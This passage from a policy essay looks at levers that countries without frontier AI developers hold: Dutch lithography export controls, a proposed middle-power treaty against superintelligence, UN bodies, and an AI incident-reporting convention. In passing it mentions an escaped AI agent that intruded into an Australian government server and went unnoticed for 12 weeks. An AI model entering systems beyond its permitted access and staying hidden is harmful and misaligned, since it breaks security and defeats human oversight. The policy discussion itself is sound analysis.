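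OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code that gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model the Act covers. If that deadline had applied to the Medicare break-in, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 17 August. But the report would have gone to European authorities, so Australia might still not have been told.

### Dutch machines

Some countries without frontier developers make things that those developers need. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only one that sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the smallest features of advanced chips. It needs a licence from the Dutch government to export them. Under American pressure, the government let a licence for China lapse in 2019, and ASML has never delivered one of these machines there. In 2023 the Netherlands also began to require export licences for the better models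 of an older type of machine.

These controls make it harder for Chinese companies to produce chips for training AI, so the Dutch government clearly has some influence over who can become a frontier developer. So far it has used that influence mostly in line with American policy. Using it against American developers would be much harder. Their chips come mainly from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, where the same machines also make chips for phones and laptops. The machines already installed there would keep working for some time, although they need ASML's parts and engineers.

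The United States could also retaliate, because ASML makes the light sources for its lithography machines in San Diego. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American companies.

China showed that autumn how much harm such a dispute can do. After the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factories, and carmakers began to run short of parts. The Dutch suspended their order after seven weeks.

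The Netherlands would be less exposed if it acted with other countries in the chip supply chain. Germany makes the mirrors for ASML's machines, Japan makes many of the chemicals that chip factories use, and South Korea makes most of the memory for AI chips.

### A treaty among countries outside the race

In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and colleagues (2025) propose that countries without frontier developers start a treaty without waiting for the United States or China. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far surpasses people in almost every field. Miotti runs ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence.

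Treaty members would accept inspections and limits on dangerous AI research at home. They would also restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the treaty, and imports of AI services from them. If an outside country continued research the treaty forbids, the penalties would rise in agreed steps, from tighter export controls to sanctions, a broad embargo and finally full economic isolation. Members would take each step together, so that an angry superpower could not easily single one of them out. In extreme cases, members could treat the development of superintelligence like an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence.

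This design is far more forceful than the TPNW, which does not penalize states that stay outside. The main objection is that it needs the countries that would risk the most by joining. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea rely on American military protection, and Taiwan needs American help against China. The United States used the same dependence in the 1970s to stop Taiwan and South Korea from building nuclear weapons. It could make similar threats to the most important suppliers or buy them off one at a time, and the remaining members would have little to withhold.

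The treaty's self-defence clause also looks like a mistake. Both superpowers have nuclear weapons, so an attack on their data centres could start a nuclear war. The United Nations Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and few governments would accept that training a model is one.

The proposal can start without every supplier, since its authors expect the coalition to gain members and influence over time. A frightening accident might persuade governments that now seem unlikely to join. Until then, a more modest treaty seems more realistic. Its members could close their markets only to developers that hid incidents or refused inspection. Few companies would give up those customers to avoid a reporting duty that OpenAI and Anthropic say they would welcome.

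### At the United Nations, and outside the room

The United Nations gives these countries a voice on AI but no control over developers. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can discuss the panel's findings. It scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. In February 2026, the Assembly approved the panel's experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

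The panel will review the evidence every year without recommending particular policies. It cannot inspect a model or make a company hand over its records. Neither the panel nor the dialogue covers military AI. A government with few AI researchers may still find the panel's reports useful for assessing a developer's claim that a product is safe.

Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei briefed the Security Council on 23 September 2026, according to the Associated Press. The Council can impose duties on every country, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so it is very unlikely to bind developers in either country against that government's wishes.

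Two days later, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for the two countries to discuss AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, Axios reported. Other countries take part in neither. They would still benefit if the talks prevented a crisis or led to limits on the most dangerous work, much as everyone benefited when Washington and Moscow dismantled warheads. But Australia would not have learned through this channel that an American company's agent was inside one of the country's servers.

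### Stronger than non-nuclear states, up to a point

Countries without frontier developers have more to bargain with than countries without nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers don't depend on foreign customers to keep their arsenals, and the largest already have plenty of fissile material. Australia's insistence that buyers use its uranium only for peaceful purposes therefore doesn't affect existing warheads. A frontier developer, however, needs new chips every year and enough customers to pay for them, so a company like Anthropic could not easily give up the European market.

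That bargaining power is greatest over finished products. A regulator can test a model on sale and ban it if the company refuses to cooperate. During training and internal testing there is no product to ban, and the regulator may not know that the model exists. It can threaten to ban the developer's other products, but this would not work on a military laboratory, which sells nothing. If a government built a model in secret, other countries would be in much the same position as they are with nuclear weapons. A ban would also do little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

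Countries without nuclear weapons have one protection that does not yet exist for AI, an international agreement to report dangerous nuclear accidents. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. Within five months, governments agreed on a convention that requires them to notify others at once of a nuclear accident that could spread dangerous radiation across borders. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT also said they would report such accidents involving their weapons.

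A similar convention for AI would be worth having even if the United States and China agreed to nothing else. It would not require anyone to give up a model. It may be needed more than the nuclear convention, because no instrument can detect an escaped agent from a neighboring country. Services Australia had not noticed the agent on its own server in the 12 weeks before OpenAI's email.
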